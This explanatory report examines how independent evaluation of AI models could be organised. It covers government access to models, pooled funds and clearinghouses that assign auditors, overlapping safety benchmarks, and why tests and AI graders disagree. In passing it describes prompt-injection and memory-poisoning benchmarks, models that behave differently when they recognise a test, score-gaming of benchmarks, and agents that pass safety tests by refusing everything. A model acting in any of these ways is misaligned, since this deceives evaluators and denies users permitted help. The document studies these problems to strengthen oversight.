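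Anthropic had already withheld one model, Mythos 5.1, from AISI and offered it only to a group of US organisations. On 22 September, Anthropic and OpenAI launched Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. In *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, Kelly (2026) describes the decision not to share these models as AISI's second blow that month.

The Telegraph reported on 11 October that the White House had reversed its request, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). Cavanaugh and Camilleri say the interruption lasted 17 days, which matches the time between the two newspaper reports, so AISI may have gone without early access for longer, particularly to Mythos 5.1. The reversal allows American companies to share their models but does not require them to.

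The American concern about security was reasonable, because a government may want to repair its own systems before anyone else gets a model that can find unknown flaws in software. But the delay meant that a government with an interest in the success of American companies decided when a foreign institute could test their products. AISI can test a model after its public release, as any customer can, but it can't then persuade the developer to fix a dangerous fault before launch.

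A British law requiring developers to share models before selling them in Britain would make AISI less dependent on developers' goodwill. But if the British and American governments made conflicting demands, a company might still have to disobey one of them or stop selling in Britain. An agreement with Washington on how long the American review may take would probably be more useful.

Public funding also makes an evaluator dependent on the ministers who provide it. AISI is part of DSIT, which wants AI companies to invest in Britain. If AISI found a serious fault in a company's model a week before a minister was due to announce that company's new data centre, the company couldn't cut AISI's budget, but the minister could. AISI would be more independent if its director had a legal right to publish findings without a minister's approval. The same concern applies to NPL, which has a four-year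 contract with DSIT and will eventually want another.

### A shared fund that chooses the assessors

Developers can pay for an assessment without choosing who does it. Koivula and Tlaie propose that leading AI companies pay into a common fund run by an independent non-profit. Each company might contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. Top companies spent between $19 billion and $100 billion, so each would owe between $9.5 million and $50 million, which they compare to the average audit fees of S&P 500 companies. Four companies paying the lowest amount would raise $38 million, nearly four times the roughly $10 million that the AI Safety Fund started with.

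Suppose a developer spends $40 billion and therefore pays in $20 million. The non-profit decides that this developer's medical chatbot needs testing, selects an assessor, and pays it $400,000. The developer has no say in the selection and can't reduce its contribution if the report is critical. The assessor knows that its next job depends on the non-profit's opinion of its work.

Koivula and Tlaie add further protections because money and choice are only two of the four parts of independence. The fund would move assessors to a different company after a set period, as Britain requires for auditors of listed companies. Assessors would have a protected way to report interference, and companies that retaliated would face sanctions. Assessors would also need enough access, perhaps in secure test environments that protect trade secrets.

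The model for this is Germany's system of technical inspection. After a steam boiler exploded at a brewery in 1865, over 20 entrepreneurs founded an association to inspect and insure boilers. It became the first TÜV, a type of organisation that now inspects cars and medical devices, among other things. The precedent is encouraging, but brewers had a strong reason to want honest inspections, because a brewer whose boiler exploded lost the brewery. An AI developer may bear only a small part of the harm from unsafe advice. Koivula and Tlaie recognise this problem and want clear liability laws and insurance discounts to give developers a similar incentive.

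They also cite the AI Safety Fund, which originally had Meridian as an outside manager, as a precedent for independent administration. Meridian had announced its closure the month before they published. A new fund would need a rule for replacing its manager that doesn't give the job to the companies that pay for the fund. The proposal also has a potential conflict of interest, since Tlaie works with SaferAI, which could apply for the fund's money.

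### A clearinghouse that assigns the auditors

*We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse*, published by the Federation of American Scientists in September 2026, proposes a similar arrangement with more government involvement. Congress would create a federal clearinghouse that accredits auditors, collects fees from developers who opt in, and assigns an auditor to each audit. The government would oversee the audit firms directly. The Federation thinks two recent Supreme Court decisions have weakened federal agencies' independence and expertise, so it doesn't want the agencies to do all the work themselves.

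The Federation exaggerates the problem a little when it says that AI safety claims rely "entirely" on companies' own tests or on vendors they select. CAISI and AISI also test models, although both usually need the developer's cooperation.

Under the clearinghouse, a developer would no longer choose its auditor or pay it directly. Suppose a developer joins and pays $1 million a year into a common account (the figures here are invented). The clearinghouse keeps $100,000 for its own staff and for checking auditors' competence. When the developer's medical chatbot is due for an audit, the clearinghouse lists the accredited firms that understand medicine and removes any that own shares in the developer or recently worked for it. It then draws one of the ten remaining firms by lot and pays that firm $900,000 for the audit, whatever the result.

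The winning firm earns the same $100,000 profit as in the earlier example, but its chance of auditing this developer again next year is now 1 in 10 whether its report is favorable or critical. As long as the developer stays in the scheme, a critical report no longer costs the firm $500,000 in future profits.

### Objections to both designs

The opt-in fee restores some of the pressure to be lenient, because the developer can leave after a critical report. If it does, the ten firms together lose the $500,000 of profit they would have shared over five years. The firm that wrote the report loses $50,000 of that on average, a tenth of what it would have lost under a direct contract. But the clearinghouse loses $1 million a year in fees, so it may start to prefer lenient auditors when it renews their accreditation, even if it still assigns them by lot. A minimum membership of five years would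 weaken the threat, because the developer would have to keep paying after a critical report.

Developers with the most to hide may never join at all. Customers and insurers could pressure them to, according to The Decoder's account of a non-profit that Miles Brundage, the lead author of *Frontier AI Auditing*, founded to promote audits. A hospital could refuse to buy a chatbot without an audit, and an insurer could charge more to cover one. This seems likely to work for products that careful organisations buy. It would work much less well for a model that a developer uses only internally, such as to speed up its own research, because no customer can refuse to buy it. Governments would probably have to require audits of those models.

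Either body could also come under the influence of the companies it deals with. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* warns that a badly designed system of assessment could "do more to protect AI companies than people". A developer might lobby for easy accreditation standards or offer well-paid jobs to clearinghouse staff, then use a clean audit to defend itself in court. A federal clearinghouse could also face pressure from the government. A president who wanted American companies to win a race with China could appoint someone who saw harsh auditors as an obstacle. The Federation worries about partisan influence on agencies, and its own clearinghouse would be vulnerable to it too.

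Drawing auditors by lot is a partial defence, because anyone can check a public draw, but it doesn't protect the clearinghouse's list of eligible auditors. The clearinghouse should publish its reasons whenever it accredits, rejects or removes an auditor, and appoint board members for fixed terms so that no company or president can easily replace them. A pooled fund under a private non-profit would be further from the government but closer to the industry. A country could have both, with the non-profit paying for assessments and the government checking how it chose the assessors, but that would add cost and delay.

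For some subjects, there may be too few auditors for assignment to matter. If only three groups can properly test whether a model helps people make biological weapons, and two of them recently took money from the developer, a lottery has only one group to choose from. The Federation wants stable funding for new auditors, which should help over several years. In the meantime, a clearinghouse could let an experienced group with a conflict advise on the method while another group runs the tests and writes the report.

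Rotation also has a drawback, because each new team has to learn how the developer stores its data and trains its models. If that takes four weeks, it uses up more than a third of an eleven-week assessment like METR's. Rotating every three or four years would waste much less time than drawing a new auditor every year, though it would give the auditor time to become friendly with the company.

Cost is a weaker objection, at least for large developers, because a levy of 0.05% takes 50 cents from every $1,000 of capital spending. A flat fee of $1 million could stop a start-up from joining, so a percentage seems fairer. But the largest companies might object to a percentage levy, because they would be paying for cheap audits of small firms with dangerous products.

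Competition law is harder to assess. Rival developers that meet to set up a fund could also agree to delay their models, or choose tests that a new competitor would fail. Koivula and Tlaie think an independent non-profit advised by industry and civil society would ease these concerns. The companies would then have no reason to discuss individual assessments with each other, and the non-profit could keep each company's data away from its rivals. A federal clearinghouse has the advantage that Congress could define in law what the companies may agree on.

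### How to test whether assignment works

Evidence from financial auditing supports the claim that payment can bias an auditor, but a government considering one of these designs also needs to know how much assigning evaluators would help with AI. It could run a trial to find out before covering a whole industry.

The trial could use a medical chatbot with a known fault, such as one that never warns customers about paracetamol in cold remedies. Half the audit firms would believe that the chatbot's maker had hired them and might hire them again. The other half would get the job from a clearinghouse for the same fee. The researchers would compare how many firms in each group reported the fault. They would need an ethics committee's approval for the deception, and would have to tell the firms afterwards that the chatbot was part of a study.

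If 30% of the firms that thought the maker had hired them failed to report the fault, compared with 10% of the firms that the clearinghouse assigned, the trial would need about 60 audits in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. At $20,000 each, the 120 short audits would cost $2.4 million. Britain may have enough assurance firms for this, though many of them sell advice rather than technical tests.

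The same trial would be impossible for the most advanced models, because too few developers build them and too few evaluators can test them. A clearinghouse could instead occasionally give the same model to two teams, one chosen by the developer and the other by lottery, and publish both reports. A few such pairs would not be enough to estimate the bias reliably, but a large disagreement would call for an explanation from both teams.

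## When overlapping tools are wasteful and when they are useful

Paying two teams to test the same chatbot can cost twice as much as paying one. The second test is worth the money if it could show that the first was wrong, or if it measures something the first left out. Replication, which means repeating a measurement independently to check it, is different from duplication, in which two groups pay to build the same thing and learn nothing from the second version.

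### Pairs of tools that look alike

Replication can reveal problems in existing results, even when it looks like waste. In *Every Eval Ever*, Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026) ran three language models on fourteen benchmarks that already had official results. One model, Pythia, had officially scored zero on a reasoning benchmark because all its recorded answers were blank. Anyone who read only the official scores would have taken that zero for poor reasoning. In the new run, Pythia gave real answers and scored badly, but above zero. On another benchmark, the two runs had used different questions although both followed the same instructions.

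Duplication is more likely in the software around a test. If two universities each write a program that sends dose questions to a chatbot and stores the answers, neither learns anything about chatbots from the other's program. For *Towards AI Accountability Infrastructure* (2024), Ojewale, Steed and colleagues interviewed 35 people who audit AI systems and found that they often built their own tools from scratch. An interviewee at a non-profit news organisation said they "almost always have to build custom scrapers" (programs that collect data from websites) and that these break all the time. Some of that work is probably duplication, but a scraper written for one website may be useless on another.

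Two tools can also compete. Both InjecAgent and AgentDojo test whether an AI agent obeys malicious instructions hidden in the emails, web pages or other data it reads. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) reports that InjecAgent has 1,054 test cases and AgentDojo has 629. InjecAgent measures only whether the attack works, while AgentDojo also measures whether the agent still does its job, so it can detect an agent that stays safe by refusing everything. Users can choose the design they prefer, and each builder has a reason to improve its own.

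Other similar tools test for different attacks. AgentPoison and MINJA both test whether an attacker can corrupt an agent's memory. AgentPoison plants harmful text directly in the stored memory, while MINJA gets it there through ordinary questions to the agent. A hospital needs AgentPoison if it distrusts a contractor with access to its database, and MINJA if it lets the public type questions to the agent. A funder that read only the titles might have rejected one as a duplicate.

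### Where the tools cluster

By September 2023, Ojewale and colleagues had found 390 tools for auditing AI. *Can AI be Accountable?* (2025) gives 435, apparently from a later version of the same survey. Of the 390, 184 help auditors choose or manage standards and 116 help them analyse a system's performance. Only 43 help discover harms, 12 give auditors access to models or data, and 2 help them communicate their results.

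The largest group includes 75 statements of principle and 41 checklists or similar self-assessments. Only 8% of the tools for standards include code or data, and some auditors found them too vague to use. Another statement of principles would not help these auditors much.

Newer surveys concentrate on benchmarks. *AISafetyBenchExplorer* (Solanke, 2026) lists 195 AI safety benchmarks released since 2018, and *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviews 210. Many benchmarks probably appear in both lists, so the two figures can't be added. Batzner and colleagues have collected results from 2,273 benchmarks, but most measure general ability rather than safety.

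Li and colleagues give the most useful breakdown of safety benchmarks for AI agents. They found 40 benchmarks that test how safely agents behave, most developed independently, and recorded the main risks each one covers. They counted some benchmarks under two risks.

| Risk | Benchmarks mainly about it |
|---|---|
| Interaction between several agents | 9 |
| Corrupted memory or stored data | 7 |
| Loss of human control | 6 |
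| Leaks of private data | 6 |
| Malicious instructions hidden in data | 5 |
| Harmful mistakes when using tools | 5 |
| Carrying out harmful requests | 4 |
| Breaking rules to reach a goal | 4 |
| Damage to the physical or wider environment | 3 |
| Unreliable or inconsistent behaviour | 0 |

Seven benchmarks touch on the last risk, inconsistency, but none focuses on it. This is a serious gap for the pharmacy chain, which needs to know whether an agent gives the same safe advice when a customer words the question differently. A funder should probably choose a first benchmark focused on consistency over a tenth one for groups of agents.

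The nine benchmarks for groups of agents also overlap. They all run in isolated test environments and give the agents only a fixed set of tools, so none shows how such a group behaves with wide powers in a real company. None of the seven memory benchmarks tests whether an agent forgets a safety instruction when it summarises a long conversation to save space.

The gaps look different depending on which tests a survey includes. *Bench-2-CoP* (Prandi, Suriani and colleagues, 2025) used an AI model to classify 194,955 questions from six benchmarks, mostly tests of knowledge and reasoning, against the risks in the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. On average, 61.6% of a benchmark's relevant questions concerned false statements and 31.2% concerned unreliable performance. No question tested whether a model could copy itself or evade human oversight. However, Li and colleagues' list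 includes RepliBench, which has 86 tasks on self-replication. So specialists had begun to cover these dangers, even though the tests that developers most often report neglected them.

Language is a clearer gap, since 165 of Solanke's 195 benchmarks are only in English. Most benchmarks also look for harms that their builders already had in mind. Yu and colleagues classified 170 of their 210 this way, and only two as able to reveal wholly unforeseen behaviour. The classification required judgment, but even a large error would leave the second group very small.

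### Division of labour and its limits

Developers and outsiders already divide some of the evaluation work. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) compared 186 reports that developers published alongside their models with 248 later sources, most from outsiders. The researchers scored each source from 0 to 3 on how much detail it gave about matters such as bias, privacy and environmental impact. Developers' reports averaged 0.77 and outside evaluations 2.64. Part of this difference probably comes from the search method, because the researchers looked for outside studies by subject, whereas a developer's report scored zero on any subject it omitted.

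Outside evaluators can't fill every gap. Only about 8% of the developers' reports mentioned the working conditions of people who label data or moderate disturbing content, and outside evaluators wrote almost nothing about those conditions. Funding another benchmark wouldn't help because the developers have the necessary information, but a law requiring them to disclose it might.

Specialisation makes sense in such a small field. Brundage and colleagues put METR's staff at roughly 21 to 50 and that of Apollo Research, another non-profit evaluator, at 15 to 20. If both spent a year building the same test, the field would waste scarce staff time as well as money. But if only one group understands a subject, nobody else can check its work. A funder may therefore want at least two groups able to test the most dangerous abilities, even if one of them usually works on something else.

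### What duplication costs

These surveys count tools but don't measure wasted spending, and a count doesn't show how many of the tools measure the same thing. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* argues that good institutional design avoids "unnecessary duplication", but doesn't estimate how much duplication there is.

The nearest figure is Batzner and colleagues' estimate that rerunning all the evaluations in their collection would cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. The true cost would be higher, because they exclude repeated runs, failed attempts, human labelling and the extra expense of testing agents. But this is what people could save by reusing the results, not what anyone has wasted. Some reruns would also be useful checks, like the one that revealed Pythia's blank answers.

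An invented example shows how large the waste could be. Suppose ten groups each spend £1 million on a safety test, including £600,000 on the same underlying software, so that the software costs them £6 million in total. If one group built it for £600,000 and each of the ten received £50,000 to adopt it, the total would be £1.1 million. The £4.9 million saved is more than AISI could have paid out in its first grant scheme.

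The saving would disappear if each group had to spend £540,000 adapting the software, which could happen if the groups test very different things. For example, a chatbot that answers medical questions and a robot that lifts patients may have little software in common.

Shared software can also spread a mistake. If the software cut off long answers before the chatbot's safety warning, all ten tests would report too many unsafe answers, and their agreement would look like strong evidence. The groups could guard against this by paying someone else to write a second version and running a sample of tests on both. That would cost another £600,000 and still save £4.3 million. Eight more versions would add very little further protection.

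Funders could measure real duplication by adding a few questions to their application forms. Each applicant could list the existing tools it had considered, explain why they were unsuitable, and estimate how much of its budget would go on software. Comparing the answers from 20 grants would show whether several teams were planning to build the same thing, and how often an applicant could revive an old tool instead. Solanke classes the code for 137 of the 195 safety benchmarks as stale, though a benchmark with a fixed set of questions may remain usable for years after its builders stop changing the code.

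### How much an extra test improves accuracy

Suppose several tests measure the same property and a buyer averages their scores. Let s² be the variance of each test's error, which is the square of its typical size. Let r be the correlation between the errors of any two tests. It is 0 if the tests err independently and 1 if they always err together. With n tests, the variance of the average is:

s²(r + (1 − r)/n)

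This follows from the variance of the sum of the n errors, which is ns² + n(n − 1)rs². The first term comes from the individual tests, and the second from the correlation between the errors of each pair of tests. Dividing by n² gives the variance of the average.

For five tests, the result is 0.2s² when r is 0 and 0.84s² when r is 0.8. If each dose test typically misses the true rate of unsafe answers by 2 percentage points, the average of five independent tests will miss by about 0.9 points. If the tests have a correlation of 0.8, their average will miss by about 1.8 points. At £2 million per test, the four extra tests would then cost the buyer £8 million and reduce the error by less than 0.2 points.

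More tests of the same kind wouldn't solve the problem, because the variance of their average can't fall below rs², where r is the correlation between the tests' errors and s² is the variance of each test's error. Two tests with a correlation of 0.5 give a variance of 0.75s², which is lower than any number of tests with a correlation of 0.8 can give. An extra test therefore reduces the variance only if its errors differ from those of the existing tests.

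Tests published by different organisations can still have related errors. Two teams might take questions from the same textbook, use the same AI model to mark answers, or hire the same experts. SecureBio, for example, works on biological risks for the European Commission, CAISI and Anthropic. If all three concluded that a model was safe, their agreement would be weaker evidence than if they had used three unconnected suppliers.

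Several scores from one benchmark are an extreme case of overlap. Solanke describes NESSiE, which reports separate scores for safety, helpfulness and both together. All three come from the same pairs of cases and the same keyword search, so a fault in the search could affect them all. A buyer therefore shouldn't treat them as independent evidence. The combined score is still useful because it exposes models that get a good safety score by refusing everything.

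Some errors may affect every test. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that models are increasingly likely to recognise some tasks as tests and behave differently than in real use. If a chatbot is more careful whenever it recognises a dose test, all five tests will undercount unsafe answers. Averaging their results won't reveal this, but checking a sample of real conversations might.

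To estimate r, buyers need some chatbots whose true rates of unsafe answers they already know, perhaps because pharmacists have reviewed thousands of real conversations. They can then see whether the tests make the same mistakes. Checking whether the tests' scores agree isn't enough, since two excellent tests will agree because both are right. Disagreement doesn't prove that errors are independent either, because the tests may measure different properties, and the formula applies only to tests of the same property. Li and colleagues ran twelve models on four benchmarks and found no evidence that the benchmarks ranked them in a similar order, but those benchmarks covered three different risks.

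### When one test becomes a target

Relying on a single test can also make that test less accurate. If every pharmacy chain chose its chatbot by one dose score, a developer could gain millions of pounds in sales by raising that score, even if its chatbot's advice didn't improve. The developer might find that the scoring rule rewards any answer ending with "ask your pharmacist", and train the chatbot to add those words to every answer. Economists and AI researchers call this Goodhart's law: a measure becomes less reliable once people treat it as a target.

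Having many benchmarks doesn't prevent this if buyers and developers pay attention to only a few. Solanke classes just 7 of the 195 safety benchmarks as popular. Prandi and colleagues reviewed documents from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and Google and found that all five had used MMLU, a set of questions on 57 subjects.

A second dose test could mark down chatbots that send everyone to a pharmacist without answering the question. The developer would then need to satisfy both tests, and giving better advice might be the easiest way to do it. But if both tests rewarded the same trick, the second would not protect against it.

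Keeping the questions secret is another possible defence. Dave and colleagues explored it in October 2026 with their simulated market of developers, consumers and benchmarks. They described every AI model by six abilities: reasoning, coding, knowledge, safety, communication and acting as an agent. Each benchmark had its own hidden weights for these abilities, and each group of consumers had its own needs. The simulation began with four benchmarks and added nine more over 40 monthly rounds.

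In each round, the developers saw their scores, updated their guesses about what the benchmarks rewarded, and divided their budgets between research, safety and product work. Language models made the decisions for developers, funders and a regulator in some runs, and fixed rules did in others. Consumers always followed fixed rules. On average, the benchmarks gave reasoning and coding more weight than consumers did, so a developer that pursued high scores would invest in the wrong mix of abilities.

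The researchers then compared a market where every benchmark was public with one where every benchmark was secret. In the runs with language models, secrecy narrowed the gap between scores and consumer satisfaction on ten benchmarks and widened it on three: instruction following, clinical reasoning and legal reasoning. Those three gaps widened in all ten runs, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

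The clinical reasoning benchmark shows how secrecy could backfire. Its public version mostly rewarded knowledge, but the developers had become better at reasoning because the benchmarks as a whole rewarded it more. The researchers gave each secret benchmark slightly different weights from its public version, which in this case moved some credit from knowledge to reasoning. This raised scores without making the models more useful to consumers. When the secret benchmarks kept the public weights, the consistent pattern disappeared.

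The results also depended on the other benchmarks in the market. In runs with fixed rules, adding a test of specialist knowledge to the starting set stopped the gaps for clinical and legal reasoning from widening. A funder therefore can't judge a benchmark entirely on its own, because existing tests influence which abilities developers improve.

These results are only hypotheses, because Dave and colleagues chose the benchmarks' weights and calculated satisfaction from assumed needs. When they considered only the consumers who cared most about safety, the result changed direction for four of the 13 benchmarks. The simulation also didn't compare one dominant benchmark with several competing ones. It does suggest that a market with 13 benchmarks can still steer developers away from what consumers need if most of the benchmarks reward the same abilities.

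### Cheaper ways to get a second opinion

A government that has paid £2 million for a dose test could check it by having a different team run the same questions again, which would cost far less than a new test, even with staff time included. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) reports that one project spent about $40,000 testing nine models on nine benchmarks, or roughly $490 for each combination. Even an expensive run of a leading model on GAIA, a benchmark for AI assistants, cost $2,829.

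A rerun can catch blank answers, wrong settings and faulty records, but not unrealistic questions from the pharmacists, because the second team would ask the same ones. To check the questions, the government could pay different pharmacists to write 150 new ones without seeing the originals. At £1,200 per question, this would cost £180,000, within the limit for one grant from AISI's Challenge Fund.

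So few questions would reveal only a large error. If the original test had found unsafe advice in 1% of answers and the new questions produced 8 unsafe answers out of 150, the difference would be hard to dismiss as chance. If the true rate were 1%, the chance of getting at least 8 would be less than 1 in 1,000. The government would then have a good reason to find out which set of questions was closer to what customers ask, and perhaps to pay for a full second test.

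## When two tools disagree about the same system

Suppose the pharmacy chain now has two reports on its chatbot. The chatbot passes a university's test and fails a charity's, and both results are labeled "safety". This is an inconsistency, meaning that two tools presented as measuring the same property give conflicting results for the same system. The manager needs to know why the results differ before deciding which to believe.

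### One chatbot, two verdicts

The university asks the chatbot 1,000 questions and finds 8 unsafe answers, a rate of 0.8%. The university's limit is 1%, so the chatbot passes. The table shows what would happen if the university changed one part of its tool to match the charity's and nothing else. All the figures are invented.

| What differs | University's choice | Charity's choice | Result after the change |
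|---|---|---|---|
| Idea of safety | Counts advice that could cause an overdose | Also counts refusals to help in an emergency | 3.8% unsafe: fail |
| Questions | 10% involve two medicines | 50% involve two medicines | 2.0% unsafe: fail |
| Settings | Includes the pharmacy's standing instructions | Leaves them out | 1.5% unsafe: fail |
| Scoring | Marks an answer unsafe if the dose is wrong | Also marks it unsafe if the daily maximum is missing | 2.5% unsafe: fail |
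| Weights | 80% dose advice, 20% privacy | 40% dose advice, 60% privacy | Combined score falls from 97.4 to 93.7, below a pass mark of 95: fail |
| Pass mark | Below 1% unsafe | Below 0.5% unsafe | 0.8% unsafe: fail |

The second row assumes that the chatbot gives unsafe advice in 0.5% of answers about one medicine and 3.5% of answers about two medicines. The row on weights assumes that both tools also test privacy, on which the chatbot scores 90 out of 100.

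The chatbot's answers change only when the questions or settings do. In the other four rows, the university and the charity read identical answers and reach opposite verdicts. The manager can settle some of these differences with facts, but the pass mark is a matter of judgement. The university's settings are better because customers will use the chatbot with its standing instructions. Sales records could show how many customers take two medicines.

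Chance is another possible cause. With 8 unsafe answers in 1,000, the true rate could plausibly be from about 0.35% to 1.6%, so the university's pass may have been due to chance. Differences between the tools can also cancel out. If the charity used harder questions but a more lenient grader, both tools might report 0.8%, and the manager would have no reason to look further.

### The same questions under different software

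In the best-known case of inconsistency in AI testing, a model's score on one set of questions depended on the program used to run the test. In 2023, users of Hugging Face's public ranking of language models noticed that Meta's LLaMA had scored much lower on the multiple-choice benchmark MMLU than in Meta's own paper. *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* describes how Hugging Face ran the benchmark with three programs. The largest LLaMA model scored 63.6% with the program from MMLU's creators, 63.7% with Stanford's HELM, and 48.8% with the Evaluation Harness from the non-profit EleutherAI.

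The programs differed mainly in how they determined the model's answer. A language model estimates how probable each possible next piece of text is. The original program compared only the probabilities of the letters A, B, C and D and took the most probable letter as the answer. HELM had the model write its answer, so a model that wrote a word instead of one of those letters got no credit. The Harness compared the probabilities of the full answers, both letter and text. The prompts also differed slightly, for example in whether they began with "Question:".

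The choice of program changed the ranking too. Falcon-40B beat the largest LLaMA model by about 4 points with the Harness but lost by 7 or 8 points with the other two programs. Volunteers then updated the Harness to match the original program. This made the scores comparable, but Hugging Face did not think any of the methods was clearly the best. For instance, considering only the four answer letters may help weak models too much.

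A year later, Stanford CRFM's *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM* (2024) tested the major models again with standard prompts, published every prompt and prediction, and compared the scores with those developers had reported. The researchers still had to make an exception to the standard prompts for Claude.

The format of a safety test can also affect its results. Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, gave five models 220 questions in both multiple-choice and open-ended form. On questions about social bias, the models gave acceptable answers 94.3% of the time in multiple-choice form and 99.2% in open-ended form. On questions about sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear, the figures were 33.7% and 53.3%. Part of each gap may come from the scoring, because a program read the multiple-choice answers while an AI model graded the open-ended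 ones.

No simple correction would make the multiple-choice and open-ended formats equivalent. On MMLU, the multiple-choice score was 9.2 points higher. On sycophancy, GPT-5.2 did best in multiple-choice form, while Claude Opus 4.6 did best in open-ended form.

A product's supporting software can change a test's format without the tester noticing. In his main experiment, Gringras tested six models alone and with three kinds of supporting software. Two kinds changed the average safety score by less than a point. The third, which splits a question into parts for separate copies of the model to answer, lowered it by 7.3 points. But most of those copies didn't receive the multiple-choice options, so some of the drop may reflect a damaged test rather than a less safe model. The effect also varied widely between models. On sycophancy, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 16.8 points lower with this software,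 while Llama 4 scored 18.8 points higher.

### How graders change a safety score

Two tools can disagree even when they score the same answers. *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* (Khan and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) collected answers from 13 open models to five benchmarks based on AI companies' usage policies, then scored every answer with all five benchmarks' methods. ForbiddenQuestions rated 97% of the answers to its own questions as unsafe. JailbreakBench's method rated only 12% of the same answers as unsafe, and the other three methods gave 29%, 35% and 45%. ForbiddenQuestions counts almost any answer to a forbidden question as unsafe, whereas JailbreakBench checks for specific harmful details.

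A model's unsafe rate typically had a standard deviation of 15.5 percentage points across scoring methods, compared with 9.9 points across sets of questions. Scoring mattered more for only 8 of the 13 models, so Khan and Hadfield-Menell describe the comparison as suggestive.

The clearest results held despite these changes. Google's Gemma 2 stayed among the three safest models throughout. Specialised models in the middle of the ranking moved much more. One finance model moved across nine places, and Meditron3, a medical model, moved across six. A pharmacy chain that wants a specialised medical model may therefore be choosing among the models whose rankings are least reliable.

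Even rewording the grader's instructions can change a score. *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (Zhang, 2026) tested 12 versions of the instructions, all with the same definition of harm, on the same grader, Claude Sonnet 4.6. The share of DeepSeek V3's answers it marked harmful ranged from 13.3% to 37.5%, depending on the wording. For GPT-4.1, the share varied by 2.1 percentage points.

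Most of this variation seems to come from requests for copyrighted material, which make up a quarter of the benchmark. The harmful rate for those requests moved by 39.6 points, while no other category moved by more than 5.4. A dose test might be less sensitive, because pharmacists can define a dangerous dose more precisely than anyone can define a harmful paraphrase. Zhang had no human judgements to compare with, so the experiment doesn't show which wording was best.

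Agreement between graders can look better than it is. Suppose two graders each mark 90% of answers safe at random. They will agree on 82% of the answers (0.9² + 0.1²) without having read any of them. Researchers correct for this with a measure called Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The two random graders would get 0. But kappa can be low even when the graders rarely disagree, if nearly every answer deserves the same mark.

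Correcting for chance matters most for the kind of advice a pharmacy chatbot gives. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Canadian AI Safety Institute, compared how six AI models graded the same answers. On automated decisions and advice in regulated fields such as finance, the graders agreed about safety 74% of the time in English. On a measure similar to kappa for several graders, which corrects for chance, their agreement was −0.04, slightly below the level expected by chance. On violence and other obvious harms, the corrected figure was 0.60.

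The graders disagreed partly because they applied different definitions of "safe". Claude Haiku 4.5 marked most of the advice unsafe on the grounds that a language model should not give it at all, while most of the other graders accepted it. Grades could also depend on the language of the answer. Gemini 2.5 Flash passed an English answer that lacked a warning but failed its Hindi translation for lacking one.

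In health, AI graders have had mixed results in matching human judgments. *MHSafeEval* (2026) compared an AI grader with two experts on 100 counselling conversations. They agreed 78 to 87% of the time, but kappa was only 0.33 to 0.39. Three AI graders did better in *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026), with kappas of 0.56 to 0.75 against a human consensus. They graded replies to users who showed signs of psychosis. The study's seven specific criteria, such as whether the reply validated a delusion, may have helped.

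Imperfect graders can still be useful for comparisons. The graders in *RAG-Safety-Bench* (2026) often disagreed about individual answers, with kappas of 0.47 to 0.66, but showed broadly the same trends over many answers. Taking a majority vote is riskier because the graders in the majority may share a mistake. For one scenario in *Latent Safety Probes* (2026), two general-purpose models agreed closely with each other (0.80) but not with a model trained specifically to classify unsafe text (0.24 and 0.28). A vote would have followed the two general-purpose models, whether or not they were right.

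### Ratings of companies' conduct

The same problem has been measured better in finance. Investors use ESG ratings, which score companies on their environmental conduct, social conduct and governance. *Aggregate Confusion* (Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon, 2022) compared six agencies' ratings of 924 companies. The correlation between two agencies' ratings ranged from 0.38 to 0.71 and averaged 0.54. The correlation between agencies' credit ratings, which estimate the chance that a borrower will default, was 0.99.

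To find the causes, Berg and colleagues sorted the agencies' 709 indicators into 64 shared categories, estimated how much weight each agency gave to each category, and divided the disagreement into three parts:

- **Measurement (56%).** Two agencies judge the same thing differently. One might assess labour practices by staff turnover and the other by the number of court cases.
- **Scope (38%).** One agency includes a subject, such as lobbying, that the other leaves out.
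- **Weight (6%).** The agencies consider the same subjects but disagree about their importance.

In the pharmacy example, scope is the definition of safety, and measurement covers the questions, settings and scoring. If AI tools followed the same pattern, agreeing on a definition of safety would still leave more than half of the disagreement. Under an alternative calculation, however, scope mattered as much as measurement, though weight still mattered little.

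An agency's general opinion of a company also seemed to influence the marks it gave in each category. A company that scored well in one category tended to score well in the same agency's other categories, and this effect explained about 15% of the variation in category scores. An AI grader that marks one answer for accuracy, safety and politeness could make a similar mistake, so it may be safer to mark each quality separately.

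The parallel with AI is limited because nobody can run a company twice under different conditions, so Berg and colleagues had to infer the causes of disagreement from existing ratings. AI testers can find them by experiment, as Khan and Hadfield-Menell did by swapping graders. The 56% figure is therefore a reason to investigate measurement in AI assessments, but it can't be taken as an estimate for them.

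More worryingly, an AI developer can often shop among assessment tools for a better result. Companies can't do this with ESG ratings, because investors pay for them.

### Choosing the kindest assessor

Suppose a developer can test an unsafe chatbot with five tools. Each tool wrongly passes an unsafe system 10% of the time, and their errors are independent. The chance that all five correctly fail the chatbot is 0.9⁵, or 59%, so the chance that at least one passes it is 41%. If the developer publishes only a passing result, buyers will think the chance of a mistake was 10%.

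This works even if every evaluator is honest. The developer gains less from trying all five tools if they tend to make the same mistakes. If they always did, the chance would stay at 10%.

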